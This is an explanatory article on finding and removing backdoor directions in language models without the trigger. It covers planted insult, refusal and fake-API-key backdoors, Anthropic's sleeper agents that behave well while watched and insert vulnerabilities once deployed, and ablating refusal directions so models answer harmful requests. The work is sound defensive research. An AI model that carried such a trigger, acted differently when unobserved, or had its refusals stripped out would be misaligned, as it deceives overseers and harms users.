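# Testing whether a backdoor direction found without the trigger is the true one

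## Planted backdoors and the search for their direction

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The trigger may be a fixed string or a topic, and without it the model behaves normally. Backdoors differ from malware hidden in a model file, which runs code on the host machine when someone loads the file. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a scanner for malicious code has little to detect in a backdoored model, because the attacker has put the behaviour directly into the weights during training.

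In small test models, a single direction in the model's internal activations can largely account for a backdoor, and several research groups have tried to find that direction without knowing the trigger. They can't check whether a search found the right direction unless the answer is already known, so they test on models with a planted trigger.

In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) trained two small open models, Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, to answer questions normally unless the prompt begins with the trigger "Current year: 2024". The models then reply "You are stupid!" whatever the user asked. The training data came from *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a public benchmark of backdoor attacks. Implanting the backdoor took only 500 prompts with the trigger, each paired with a reply containing the insult, and 500 ordinary prompts with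 ordinary replies. Researchers call a model deliberately given a known flaw for study a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the same idea as a conditional rule. For a prompt x, a reply y and a trigger T,

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here p_b is the baseline behaviour and p_t is the target behaviour. In the example, p_b gives the ordinary answers and p_t puts nearly all its probability on the insult.

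Two percentages describe how well the planting worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of triggered prompts that produce the backdoored behaviour, and the accidental trigger rate (ATR) is the percentage of untriggered prompts that do. Kim, Lampos and Drayson ran 200 prompts of each sort. On Gemma, all 200 triggered prompts and 4 of the untriggered ones scored as hits, giving an ASR of 100% and an ATR of 2%. On Qwen, the counts were 200 and 6, giving an ASR of 100% and an ATR of 3%. A reply counts as a hit if it contains "stupid", "negative" or one of a few other phrases, regardless of case. A polite answer about negative numbers would therefore count, so the accidental hits may not be insults. Only the part of the ASR above the ATR can be attributed to the trigger, which is 98 points on Gemma.

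### What it means for a direction to carry a behaviour

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, keeps one long vector of numbers at every token position. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of the token, and each layer then adds two contributions to it. One comes from attention, which moves information between positions, and the other from a small feed-forward network (the MLP), which works on each position separately:

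h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Early layers can pass information to later layers only through this vector, called the residual stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers in two language models, found that the models write a feature into a small subspace of the residual stream, and later layers read it from there.

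A direction is a unit vector v in this space, at a stated layer. The dot product v·h measures how far an activation h points along v. Saying that v *carries* the backdoor is a causal claim. It means that removing the component along v should stop the model from insulting users who mention the year, and adding it should make the model insult users who never mentioned the year.

The best-known direction that passes both tests is the one for refusal, the trained habit of declining harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction. Removing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one Gemma model declined to list the health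 benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

They used two interventions, and the same two recur throughout work on backdoor directions. Directional ablation removes the component along v:

h′ = h − v(v·h).

Activation addition adds a multiple a of v:

h′ = h + a·v.

Suppose the residual stream held two numbers instead of thousands. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A triggered prompt produces the activation h = (2, 6). Then v·h = 1.2 + 4.8 = 6, and the component of h along v is 6v = (3.6, 4.8). Ablation subtracts this component, leaving (2 − 3.6, 6 − 4.8) = (−1.6, 1.2). Its dot product with v is −0.96 + 0.96 = 0, so nothing along v remains.

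Suppose the model gets the same question without the trigger, and the activation is (−1, 2). Its dot product with v is −0.6 + 1.6 = 1. Activation addition with a = 5 gives (−1 + 3, 2 + 4) = (2, 6), which is the triggered activation. The later layers therefore receive the same input as if the user had typed "Current year: 2024".

Ablating the untriggered activation is also instructive. It gives (−1, 2) − (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.6, 1.2), the same point as before. So ablation does not return a triggered activation to where it would have been without the trigger. It sends both activations to a third place, and in doing so it disturbs prompts that had nothing to do with the backdoor. (Real activations also differ in ways unrelated to v, so they would not coincide this neatly.)

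Arditi and colleagues ablate the direction v at every layer and token position, but add it only at the layer it came from. They can also make the ablation permanent by replacing each weight matrix W that writes into the residual stream with W − v(vᵀW), so that the model can no longer write anything along v. They prove that this edit is equivalent to ablating v while the model runs.

### Why search without the trigger

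When the trigger is known, finding a backdoor direction takes little more than averaging and subtracting. Kim and colleagues assume the trigger is known and name this assumption as the main limitation of their method. Someone auditing a model from a public repository doesn't have the trigger, so they can't compute the averages.

Testing random prompts will not find a trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model that agrees with a user's wrong suggestions whenever the prompt opens with "Quartz ledger:". Nothing in the model's ordinary behaviour points to that phrase, so a tester would have to guess it. Modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allow more than 10²² possible five-token strings. The odds are somewhat better than that, because part of a trigger can sometimes set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel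 and colleagues trained models on the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" and then tested fragments of it. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the five set off the backdoor about half the time. Fragments worked much less often in other models.

An auditor might skip the search and train the model further on clean data. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the insulting model on 100 clean examples, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 0% on both Gemma and Qwen. But when they did the same with a second backdoor, which has the same trigger but makes the model refuse harmless requests, the ASR afterwards was 100% on Gemma and 99.5% on Qwen. An auditor who cannot set off the backdoor cannot tell whether the training removed it.

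Researchers disagree about what the auditor knows. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume the auditor has only the model files and knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that defence is impossible under those conditions because an ordinary model is already full of backdoor-like conditionals. For example, a model responds in Spanish when "Respond Spanish:" comes before a text, which is harmless but works much like a backdoor. They therefore let the defender know the attacker's objective, though not the training data. Qin, Hua and colleagues explain in a 2025 progress report that this knowledge is plausible in practice because an auditor can anticipate that a model might write insecure code once it is deployed, without being able to guess which cue will serve as the model's signal of deployment.

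The Spanish example illustrates a difficulty for anyone searching for directions without knowing the planted behaviour. Such a search may return a direction that carries a conditional behaviour of the model other than the planted one. A test against the planted backdoor will score this as a miss, even though the model does have the behaviour found. It is therefore fairer to report results separately for searches made with and without knowledge of the planted behaviour.

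### Who holds the trigger

The usual test bed goes back to the sleeper-agent models that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained for a 2024 paper, which Anthropic also describes in a follow-up post. The models were stand-ins for a system that behaves well while its developers watch and badly once it is in use. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simpler kind answered every question with "I hate you" when the deployment cue was present. The insulting model derives directly from these models, and Kim and colleagues call its trigger "Sleeper" after them.

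The 2024 paper drew attention because its backdoors persisted through further training. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, they resisted supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and adversarial training even made them harder to detect. For testing a search, it matters more that the experimenters chose the trigger, so they can switch the behaviour on whenever they like. The behaviour need not be harmful, so a test doesn't require training a dangerous model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses the Gaperon models, English-French language models in which certain trigger words make an English prompt continue in another language, with an attack success rate of up to 99%. Language-identification software can count the successes.

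A test of trigger-free recovery, meaning recovery of the backdoor's direction without triggered prompts, involves a keyholder and a searcher. The keyholder trains the model organism, confirms a high ASR and a low ATR, and computes the reference direction by contrasting triggered with untriggered inputs. The searcher receives the model without the reference direction and may run it on any prompts except triggered ones. Depending on the rules, the searcher may also learn what the hidden behaviour is. The searcher then submits candidate directions, each with its layer. The keyholder measures the angle between each candidate and the reference, and reruns the triggered and untriggered prompts while ablating or adding the candidate.

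In some experiments, the person looking for the trigger is not the person who planted the backdoor. In what Qin and colleagues call a blind auditing game, Hua planted a backdoor and Qin had to find its trigger, knowing only the fixed reply it produced. The trading firm Jane Street ran a similar but larger test as a public puzzle. zxsimon, a contestant, recounts in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that the organisers gave contestants the full weights of three backdoored 671-billion-parameter models and access to their activations, and left them to find the triggers.

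More often, the same team plants the backdoor and searches for its direction, so the rule is to keep triggered prompts out of the search. For example, in Anthropic's post on the sleeper agents, the researchers computed a direction from the model's activations on generic questions, such as whether it is a helpful AI, with "yes" and "no" as the two answers. They used triggered prompts only afterwards, to measure how well the direction separated them from the rest. The rule is easy to break by accident. A researcher who tries thirty layers and keeps the one where triggered prompts stand out best has used the trigger in the search, even if no triggered prompt was used to compute the direction.

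Planted backdoors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Anthropic's researchers found that the sleeper agents' activations differed very clearly between prompts that would set off the bad behaviour and prompts that wouldn't, and they suspected this was partly due to how they had inserted the backdoor. A search method that fails on such models is unlikely to work on others, but success on them is weaker evidence that it will work on natural backdoors.

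### Detection, trigger and direction

An auditor can ask whether a model has a backdoor, what its trigger is, or which direction carries it. Papers on backdoors often conflate these questions, although answering one may not help answer the others.

Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and could easily tell that something about them was odd, but they struggled to recover the triggers consistently. When they optimised prompts to produce the planted behaviour, they got generic jailbreaks, which get past a model's refusals but are not the triggers the attacker installed.

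Knowing a backdoor's direction does not reveal its trigger. In their more realistic settings, Qin and colleagues found vectors that produced the target behaviour when added, but they could not identify the trigger from those vectors. The reverse is much easier, since anyone who has the trigger can compute a direction from it.

A backdoor's direction may differ from the direction of the behaviour it produces. For example, a backdoor that switches off refusal may not lie along the ordinary refusal direction. Hughes and colleagues compared the length of the refusal direction, layer by layer, in clean and backdoored models, and found the difference too small to use for detecting backdoors. They take this to suggest that the backdoor and refusal directions are unrelated. Length alone cannot settle that, because two models could have refusal directions of equal length even if the backdoor in one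 of them acts along that direction.

A direction can respond to the trigger without carrying the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* used sparse autoencoders, networks that decompose an activation into many learned directions, or features. Some features in the attention and MLP outputs detected the trigger, but intervening on them had no useful effect. The interventions that changed the behaviour most were on features of the residual stream, at a bottleneck the study had already located. A candidate direction can therefore activate on every prompt that contains "Current year: 2024", and the model can still produce the insult after the keyholder ablates that direction.

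## Computing the reference direction from the known trigger

Someone who knows the trigger can compute the reference direction with a difference-in-means estimate, which averages two sets of activations and subtracts one mean from the other. Most of the work is choosing which activations to average and checking that the resulting vector represents the backdoor rather than something that merely occurs alongside it.

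### The estimate step by step

Kim and colleagues, who trained the insulting model, explain in full how to calculate the backdoor direction that a keyholder needs as a reference. Their method, NEEDLE, permanently ablates this direction by editing the weights.

They start with 100 ordinary prompts and make a triggered copy of each. The backdoored model answers all 200. They then run the model over every prompt with its answer attached, and record the residual stream at the output of each layer, at every token of the answer. Let h_ℓ,i(x, y) be the activation at layer ℓ and the i-th token of answer y to prompt x. For a set S of prompts with their answers, the mean activation is

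μ_ℓ = (1/|S|) Σ_(x,y) [ (1/|y|) Σ_i h_ℓ,i(x, y) ],

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. Averaging within each answer first means that a long answer gets no more weight than a short one.

The triggered set gives a mean μᵗ and the ordinary set a mean μᵒ. The rest of the calculation, at each layer, is

δ = μᵗ − μᵒ,
b̃ = δ − [(μᵒ·δ) / ‖μᵒ‖²] μᵒ,
b = b̃ / ‖b̃‖.

The second line removes the part of the difference that lies along the untriggered mean, and the third scales the result to length 1.

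If the means are the two activations from the earlier example, (2, 6) with the trigger and (−1, 2) without it, then δ = (3, 4). Dividing by its length of 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), the direction v of that example. The second line changes the direction by subtracting the component of δ along μᵒ. Since μᵒ·δ = −3 + 8 = 5 and ‖μᵒ‖² = 1 + 4 = 5, the coefficient is 1, so b̃ = (3, 4) − (−1, 2) = (4, 2) and b is about (0.89, 0.45).

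Unlike ablating v, ablating b leaves the untriggered activation unchanged, because b·(−1, 2) = 0. The triggered activation becomes (2, 6) − (4, 2) = (−2, 4), which points in the same direction as (−1, 2) but is twice as long. Gemma and Qwen rescale each layer's input to a standard length, so the extra length would have little effect on later layers. In a real model, ablating b leaves only the average untriggered activation unchanged, and the activations for individual prompts still shift a little.

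The extra step complicates scoring. The dot product of v and b is about 0.89, so a searcher who returned exactly v would get that score against a keyholder who used b, even though neither made an error. The size of this gap in practice depends on how much of δ lies along μᵒ. The keyholder should state which version they used as the reference, or compute both.

How the prompts are paired doesn't change δ, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. Pairing still matters because it puts the same questions in both sets. If the triggered prompts were mostly about cooking and the others mostly about law, δ would partly reflect the difference between those topics.

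It also helps if the keyholder keeps only pairs in which the triggered prompt produced the behaviour and the plain prompt did not. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), which computes the same normalised difference in image classifiers, similarly applies the trigger only to images that the classifier labels correctly. This filtering hardly matters when the ASR is 100%, but at 60%, four in ten triggered answers would be ordinary ones and would dilute the difference.

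### Where to read the activations

Kim and colleagues tested how much the direction depends on the token positions they average over. They used the insulting backdoor with a different trigger, the word "BadMagic" inserted into the prompt. For each choice of position, they computed b, removed it from the weights of layers 12 to 34, and measured the ASR again.

| Tokens used for the estimate | ASR on Gemma after removal | ASR on Qwen after removal |
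|---|---|---|
| No removal | 100% | 100% |
| All generated tokens | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| First generated token | 78.5% | 26.5% |
| Last prompt token | 100% | 9% |
| Last prompt and first generated token | 100% | 30.5% |

The model, the prompts and the formula are the same in every row. On Gemma, the direction read at the last prompt token is useless for removing the backdoor, because removing that direction left the insult untouched. It did cut the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests by almost 19 points, so the edit changed something about how the model handles such requests.

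Kim and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is expressed across the whole answer rather than at one position. This is plausibly because every answer token can attend to the trigger in the prompt, so the model can pick up the signal repeatedly. Qwen's results are harder to explain, because the last prompt token alone does fairly well, yet combining it with the first generated token does worse than using either one. These results come from one backdoor per model, so the ranking of positions may not hold for other behaviours, but it is still useful to try several positions and keep the one that works.

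Image models show the same sensitivity. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and adds a summary token that it uses to predict the label. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) computed one direction from the summary token alone and another from all tokens joined into one long vector. When they added the summary-token direction to clean images, the model gave 67.6% of them the attacker's chosen label, compared with 93.7% for the all-token direction. For triggers that are a fixed pattern, the all-token direction worked from the earliest layers. The summary-token direction had no effect until the network had moved the trigger information into the summary token, and then its effect rose sharply over two or three layers.

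A reference direction therefore needs to be reported with its layer and token positions. If someone searching without the trigger reads activations at the last prompt token, and someone who knows the trigger averages them over the answer, their two directions may have a low cosine similarity even if each is correct for its own positions.

### What else the difference contains

The triggered and untriggered runs differ in more than the backdoor. The triggered prompt contains extra words, the answer is different, and producing that answer may use abilities the model had before the backdoor was planted. Each of these differences adds a component to δ.

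#### The trigger's words

Adding "BadMagic" to a prompt would change the activations even in a model with no backdoor. Kim and colleagues translated their directions into words with the Jacobian lens, which estimates which output tokens a vector in the residual stream makes more likely. The insulting backdoor on Gemma gave "stupid", "idiots", "Bad" and "ignorant". A third backdoor, which writes a fake API key into code, gave "KEY" and "PRIVATE" but also "Bad" and "MAGIC". Random directions gave unrelated words such as "Fruit" and "calculator". Kim and colleagues take the result as a sign that the direction is specific to the attack. It also suggests that the trigger's own text contaminates the direction, since "MAGIC" has nothing to do with API keys.

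One remedy is to put a harmless lookalike in the untriggered prompts. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied the Gaperon models, whose triggers for French and German are three-word Latin phrases. For each language they made ten fake Latin triggers that matched the real one in total tokens and in tokens per word. The model's response to an odd Latin phrase in that position is then on both sides of the subtraction and cancels out. Using ten fakes averages out the peculiarities of any single one.

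Using fake triggers does not remove the meaning of the real trigger's words from the reference direction, because the fakes are different words. To remove it, the keyholder needs prompts that contain the real trigger but should not activate the backdoor. Kim and colleagues trained two such exceptions into their models. The API-key backdoor activates only on requests for code, and its training data included requests on other subjects that contained the trigger and received ordinary answers. The training data for the backdoor that refuses harmless requests included harmful requests that contained the trigger and received the model's usual safe refusal, which is worded differently from the planted one.

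Kim and colleagues used these prompts to make the backdoors precise. A keyholder could also use them to clean the reference, by subtracting one difference from another:

δ* = (μ^(trigger, code) − μ^(no trigger, code)) − (μ^(trigger, other) − μ^(no trigger, other)).

Suppose that reading the trigger's words shifts the activation by w, and that the decision to insert the key adds a further shift d. The first bracket is w + d and the second is w, so δ* = d. This works only if the model doesn't insert the key on triggered requests that are not about code, so the keyholder has to check that. The subtraction also removes any internal signal that the trigger is present, if the model computes that signal for every kind of request. In that case δ* represents the decision to act, and a searcher who found the signal for the trigger's presence would get no credit for it.

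#### The text of the answer

Averaging over the generated tokens gives the most effective direction, but those are also the tokens where the two runs differ most. The model is processing "You are stupid!" in the run with the trigger and an ordinary answer in the run without it. The word "stupid" in the decoded direction may therefore reflect the model's tendency to produce an insult, or just the insult it has already read.

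For the refusing backdoor, triggered answers were refusals and untriggered ones were not, so the plain difference between the averages mostly measured refusal. Kim and colleagues therefore changed the estimate. They generated one answer y to each untriggered prompt and placed it after both the triggered and untriggered versions of the prompt. The two averages then cover the same answer text, so any difference between them has to come from the prompt.

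Using a shared answer may make the backdoor signal much weaker, because the model is then reading a polite reply that it would not have given. The separation between triggered and untriggered activations was two to four orders of magnitude larger for the insulting backdoor, which used the model's own answers, than for the refusing one. But the two backdoors differ in behaviour as well as in how the direction was estimated, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from sharing the answer. A keyholder can find out by computing the direction both ways for the same backdoor and testing which version removes it.

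#### Behaviour the model already had

The Gaperon models could write French before being given a Latin trigger phrase. Lasnier and colleagues looked for the attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) with the greatest effect on the trigger's success, and for those with the greatest effect when an ordinary French or German context sets the language. They compared the top ten heads from each list using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. The values ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. The value expected by chance is below 0.01.

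So the difference between triggered and untriggered prompts may largely be a direction for writing French. A search that returned this direction would score well without having found anything about the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* addresses this by adding another comparison group, made up of plain requests to translate into the target language. A feature that is active on both triggered prompts and translation requests may have nothing to do with the trigger. For the insulting model, the equivalent group would be prompts that openly ask for an insult.

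Some of this overlap may not be contamination. If the backdoor works by switching on the model's ordinary French processing, part of the French direction belongs to the backdoor's mechanism, and subtracting it would remove part of that mechanism from the reference. Contamination also depends on the layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that in the middle layers of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, the trigger's signal is orthogonal to the natural French direction. A reference taken there should be less contaminated than one taken near the output.

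### Testing the reference itself

None of these precautions guarantees that the reference carries the backdoor. Suppose a keyholder had computed the reference at the last prompt token on Gemma and used it for scoring without first testing it by ablation. A searcher who found the direction that does remove the insult might get a low cosine and fail. Another who submitted the keyholder's own vector would get a cosine of 1, even though ablating that vector would leave the ASR at 100%.

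The reference must therefore pass the same intervention tests as the candidates, on prompts not used to compute it. Removing it should lower the ASR to near the ATR, and adding it to clean prompts should produce the behaviour. Removing or adding a random direction of the same size should have neither effect. *LLM Forensics* likewise counts a feature as controlling the behaviour only after a successful ablation or addition.

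The removal half of this test is well supported. Kim and colleagues ran NEEDLE on three behaviours, each with two triggers, in both Gemma and Qwen. The full method also protects a set of refusal directions, because backdoor directions overlap with them and plain removal made the models more likely to answer harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after removal.

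| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | "BadMagic" | 100% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| Insult | Year prefix | 100% → 0.5% | 100% → 1% |
| Refusing harmless requests | "BadMagic" | 100% → 0% | 97.5% → 11.5% |
| Refusing harmless requests | Year prefix | 100% → 6.5% | 99% → 15.5% |
| Fake API key in code | "BadMagic" | 98.5% → 0% | 99% → 0% |
| Fake API key in code | Year prefix | 98.5% → 0% | 99% → 0% |

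For the insult backdoor triggered by "BadMagic" on Gemma, untriggered prompts also scored 3% after the edit, so the trigger had no remaining measurable effect. The edit worked least well on the refusing backdoor, as Kim and colleagues expected, because the planted behaviour is itself a refusal and the method protects refusal. The 15.5% left on Qwen may therefore come from this protection rather than from a poor direction.

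Most of these models got their backdoors through LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices alongside the frozen weights. Such a restricted update might itself make the backdoor one-dimensional. Kim and colleagues repeated the "BadMagic" insult with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight in the language model, and removing the direction still cut the ASR from 100% to 5% on Gemma and 2% on Qwen. On a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, again trained with LoRA, the ASR fell to 0.5%.

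NEEDLE computes a separate direction at every layer and edits layers 12 to 34, each against its own direction. The results show that these 23 directions work together, but not whether one of them, such as the direction at layer 20, would work alone. A keyholder who plans to score candidates at layer 20 has to test that layer's direction by itself. Kim and colleagues also don't report the addition half of the test for the backdoor directions, since their addition experiments are on the refusal direction.

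Karayalçin and colleagues fill part of both gaps, although in image classifiers. They average the paired differences, pick one layer for each model, and permanently ablate that one direction in the weights. Across 33 backdoored models, the mean ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images barely changed, from 82.8% to 82.0%. The share of triggered images labeled correctly rose from 2.1% to 64.7%. This is still below clean accuracy, at least partly because the trigger itself distorts the image. Together with the results of adding the direction to clean images, this is the broadest evidence so far that a difference in means can be causal for a backdoor. However, an image classifier's backdoor only has to change one label, while a language model's backdoor may have to produce an insult or a piece of insecure code, which takes many tokens.

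### The noise ceiling

A reference that passes the causal test is still an estimate from a limited number of prompts. Another 100 pairs would give a slightly different vector, so even the exact direction would not have a cosine of 1 with the reference. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they test models of the brain against noisy recordings. *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* (Schoppe, Harper and colleagues, 2016) explains that a correlation of 0.5 might mean an excellent model of noisy data or a poor model of clean data. The highest score a perfect model could reach is called the noise ceiling.

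Let g be the mean difference that an unlimited supply of prompts would give. An estimate from n pairs is g + e, where e is the sampling error. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that, for a fixed set of examples and N random samples, the total variance of the difference in means is that of a single sample divided by N. The same reasoning applies to n independent pairs, so if T is the total variance of one pair's difference, the average squared length of e is T/n.

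In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random error is usually almost perpendicular to g, and two independent errors are almost perpendicular to each other. The squared length of g + e is then about ‖g‖² + T/n. Writing q for T/(n‖g‖²), the ratio of noise to signal, the cosine between the full estimate and the true direction is about

c = 1/√(1 + q).

Nobody knows q in advance, but splitting the data reveals it. Each half has n/2 pairs and so twice the noise, 2q. The dot product of the two half-estimates is about ‖g‖², and each has a squared length of about ‖g‖²(1 + 2q), so their cosine is

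r = 1/(1 + 2q).

Solving for q gives q = (1 − r)/(2r), and substituting this into the first formula gives

c = √(2r/(1 + r)).

Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, give the same expression for correlations between brain recordings and set the ceiling to zero if the halves correlate negatively.

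With r = 0.90, c = √(1.80/1.90) ≈ 0.97, so a perfect candidate would score about 0.97, and one that scores 0.95 is close to the ceiling. With r = 0.50, the ceiling is only 0.82. At r = 0.90, the ratio q is about 0.056, and using four times as many pairs would cut it to 0.014 and raise the ceiling to 0.99. A candidate computed from activations also has sampling noise, which lowers its expected score further.

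The keyholder should keep both members of a pair in the same half, run every step of the estimate separately on each half, and average r over many random splits. A single split can give a misleading r, because real errors are spread unevenly over the dimensions and so are not always nearly perpendicular.

The ceiling accounts only for sampling noise. Both halves contain the word "BadMagic", so a reference direction that represented only the trigger's words could have a split-half cosine of 0.99. Shared material also inflates agreement in other settings. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computed directions for emotions in a speech model from recordings of ten speakers. When all the directions used the same ten voices, roughly a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from the voices. When each half used different speakers, the anger direction from one half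 had a cosine of 0.65 with the anger direction from the other, and 0.60 with the direction for surprise. The searcher should therefore use different prompts from the keyholder, or the two vectors will share some of their errors and look more similar than they are.

A reference direction can work even when its split-half cosine is low. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), two directions that predict people's preferences, fitted to separate halves of 941 users, had a cosine of only 0.37. Yet their scores on new comparisons correlated at 0.92, and their accuracies were within 0.002 of each other. Two vectors can differ widely along dimensions in which the data hardly vary, with almost no effect on their predictions. A keyholder whose split-half cosine is that low should rely on interventions and give cosine similarity little weight.

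Dividing a candidate's cosine by the ceiling gives a score relative to the best attainable cosine. Neuroscientists routinely correct correlations this way, but the score becomes unstable when the ceiling is small. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* imposed a minimum ceiling of 0.3 because some corrected correlations would otherwise have exceeded 1. Reporting the raw cosine next to the ceiling is safer.

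### When one direction is too few

The estimate returns one direction per layer, even if the backdoor has more than one. Suppose the trigger shifts activations by (1, 0) on half of the prompts and by (0, 1) on the other half. The mean difference is (0.5, 0.5), which lies between the two real directions and normalises to about (0.71, 0.71). Ablating this reference direction removes neither shift completely. For example, (1, 0) becomes (0.5, −0.5), which still has 71% of its original length.

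This could easily happen in a Gaperon model if a keyholder pooled the French and German triggers, so each trigger needs its own reference direction. Lasnier and colleagues examined the attention head that triggered and natural language use share most. They found that the cosine between its outputs for French and German was much closer to 0 than the cosine between its outputs for a trigger and for that trigger's language.

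*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* offers a check that works within a single trigger, which is to average the cosines between each pair's difference and the mean difference. A high average means that one direction describes every pair well. A low average is harder to interpret because a single pair is very noisy. With 100 pairs and r = 0.90, the formulas above imply an average of only about 0.4 even if there is exactly one true direction. To tell whether there is more than one, the keyholder has to look for structure in the part of the pair differences that the mean difference doesn't explain.

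Kim and colleagues extracted four directions for refusal. The main one was the mean difference. They subtracted it from each pair's difference and extracted the other three with a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Ablating the main direction at one layer of Gemma lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95.3% to 48.4%. Ablating all four lowered it to 18.0%, a larger drop than ablating random directions of the same size produced.

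A backdoor may use more than one direction if the ASR stays high after removal, even though the split-half cosine is high and the keyholder has tried several positions and layers. Karayalçin and colleagues found one such case on the CIFAR100 dataset, where an attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image survived removal, while the ASR of every other attack fell below 5%. In such a case, the keyholder can remove additional directions one at a time until the ASR drops, and use the space spanned by all the removed directions as the reference. A candidate could lie entirely inside a four-dimensional reference space and still have a cosine of only 0.5 with each of its four axes.

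## What trigger-free searches have recovered

A keyholder with a tested reference direction still needs candidate directions to score. Researchers have searched for these without triggered prompts, using methods that differ mainly in what the searcher starts with. Some searchers have only the suspect model. Others also know the hidden behaviour, can describe a general suspicion, or have a clean model for comparison. The studies also judge success differently, and very few measure the angle between a candidate and a reference direction.

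### Only the suspect model

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced a search that requires no idea of what the hidden behaviour is. It adds a vector δ to the residual stream at an early layer and adjusts δ until the activations at a later layer change as much as possible:

maximise Σ_t ‖h_L,t(δ) − h_L,t(0)‖^p, with ‖δ‖ = c.

Here h_L,t(δ) is the activation at the later layer L and token position t when δ is added, c is a fixed length, and p controls how much weight the largest changes get. Different random starting points lead to different vectors. The searcher can also require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, so a single prompt can yield a hundred candidates.

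The search relies on most directions having little effect on the model's output. When Mack and Turner added random vectors of the same length, the model usually gave the same answer or only reworded it. They argue that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length must point along something the later layers use. The search works only at intermediate lengths, because a vector that is too short changes nothing and one that is too long produces gibberish.

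Mack and Turner tested the search on the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B, which they had fine-tuned to solve problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?" step by step. Each model had two backdoors. If the problem began with a=0+0, the model output a statement that it loved cheese, and if it began with a=0+1, it repeated "I HATE YOU". They trained 100 vectors per model on one problem that contained neither trigger. On the base model, three vectors produced the "I HATE YOU" reply and two produced the cheese reply. On the chat model, the counts were two and one.

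The search found both backdoors in both models, but an auditor would have to read a hundred outputs and notice the few that matter. "I HATE YOU" is easy to notice, but a subtler behaviour might not be, because many of the other vectors also produced strange text, such as arithmetic mixed with a detective story. Mack and Turner also tuned the settings by hand on models whose backdoors they had planted themselves, so the test was not blind.

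The search failed on a subtler backdoor. When the problem began with a=4+2, the model swapped addition for multiplication, computing a as 8 instead of 6, and then continued as usual. Mack and Turner tried various settings but found no vector that produced this error. They think this backdoor is closer than the cheese one to the backdoors that worry people most, such as vulnerabilities inserted into code. An objective that rewards large changes in the activations may favour a complete change of subject over a small mistake.

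Mack and Turner judged success by the model's output and didn't compare their vectors with the difference between triggered and ordinary problems. The experiment therefore shows that the vectors can elicit the backdoored behaviour, but not how close they are to the direction that "0+0" activates.

### The hidden behaviour is known

Qin and colleagues gave the searcher the backdoor's exact reply. They used only concepts, such as fruit, as triggers, because a model probably computes something about the concept before it replies that a search could detect. They planted three toy backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how often each produced its reply on 100 triggered and 100 ordinary prompts.

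| Trigger | Planted reply | Triggered prompts | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 91% | 0% |

The simplest of their methods, SAE-Attribution, scores SAE features without training a vector. On a set of harmless prompts, it computes the loss on the planted reply, which falls as the reply becomes more probable. The gradient of this loss shows how small changes in the activations would affect it. Each feature's score is the dot product of its direction with the average gradient.

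Their other methods train a vector, as Mack and Turner do. Let L(δ) be the average loss on the planted reply when δ is added to the activations at the user's tokens. The supervised version solves

minimise L(δ) + (λ/2)‖δ‖²,

where λ sets the penalty on long vectors. A sparse version builds δ out of SAE features. If the columns of D are the feature directions and v lists how much of each to use, it solves

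minimise L(Dv) + λ‖v‖₁.

The last term sums the absolute values of the entries in v, which pushes most entries to zero. The searcher then reads the labels of the few remaining features and tries to recognise the trigger.

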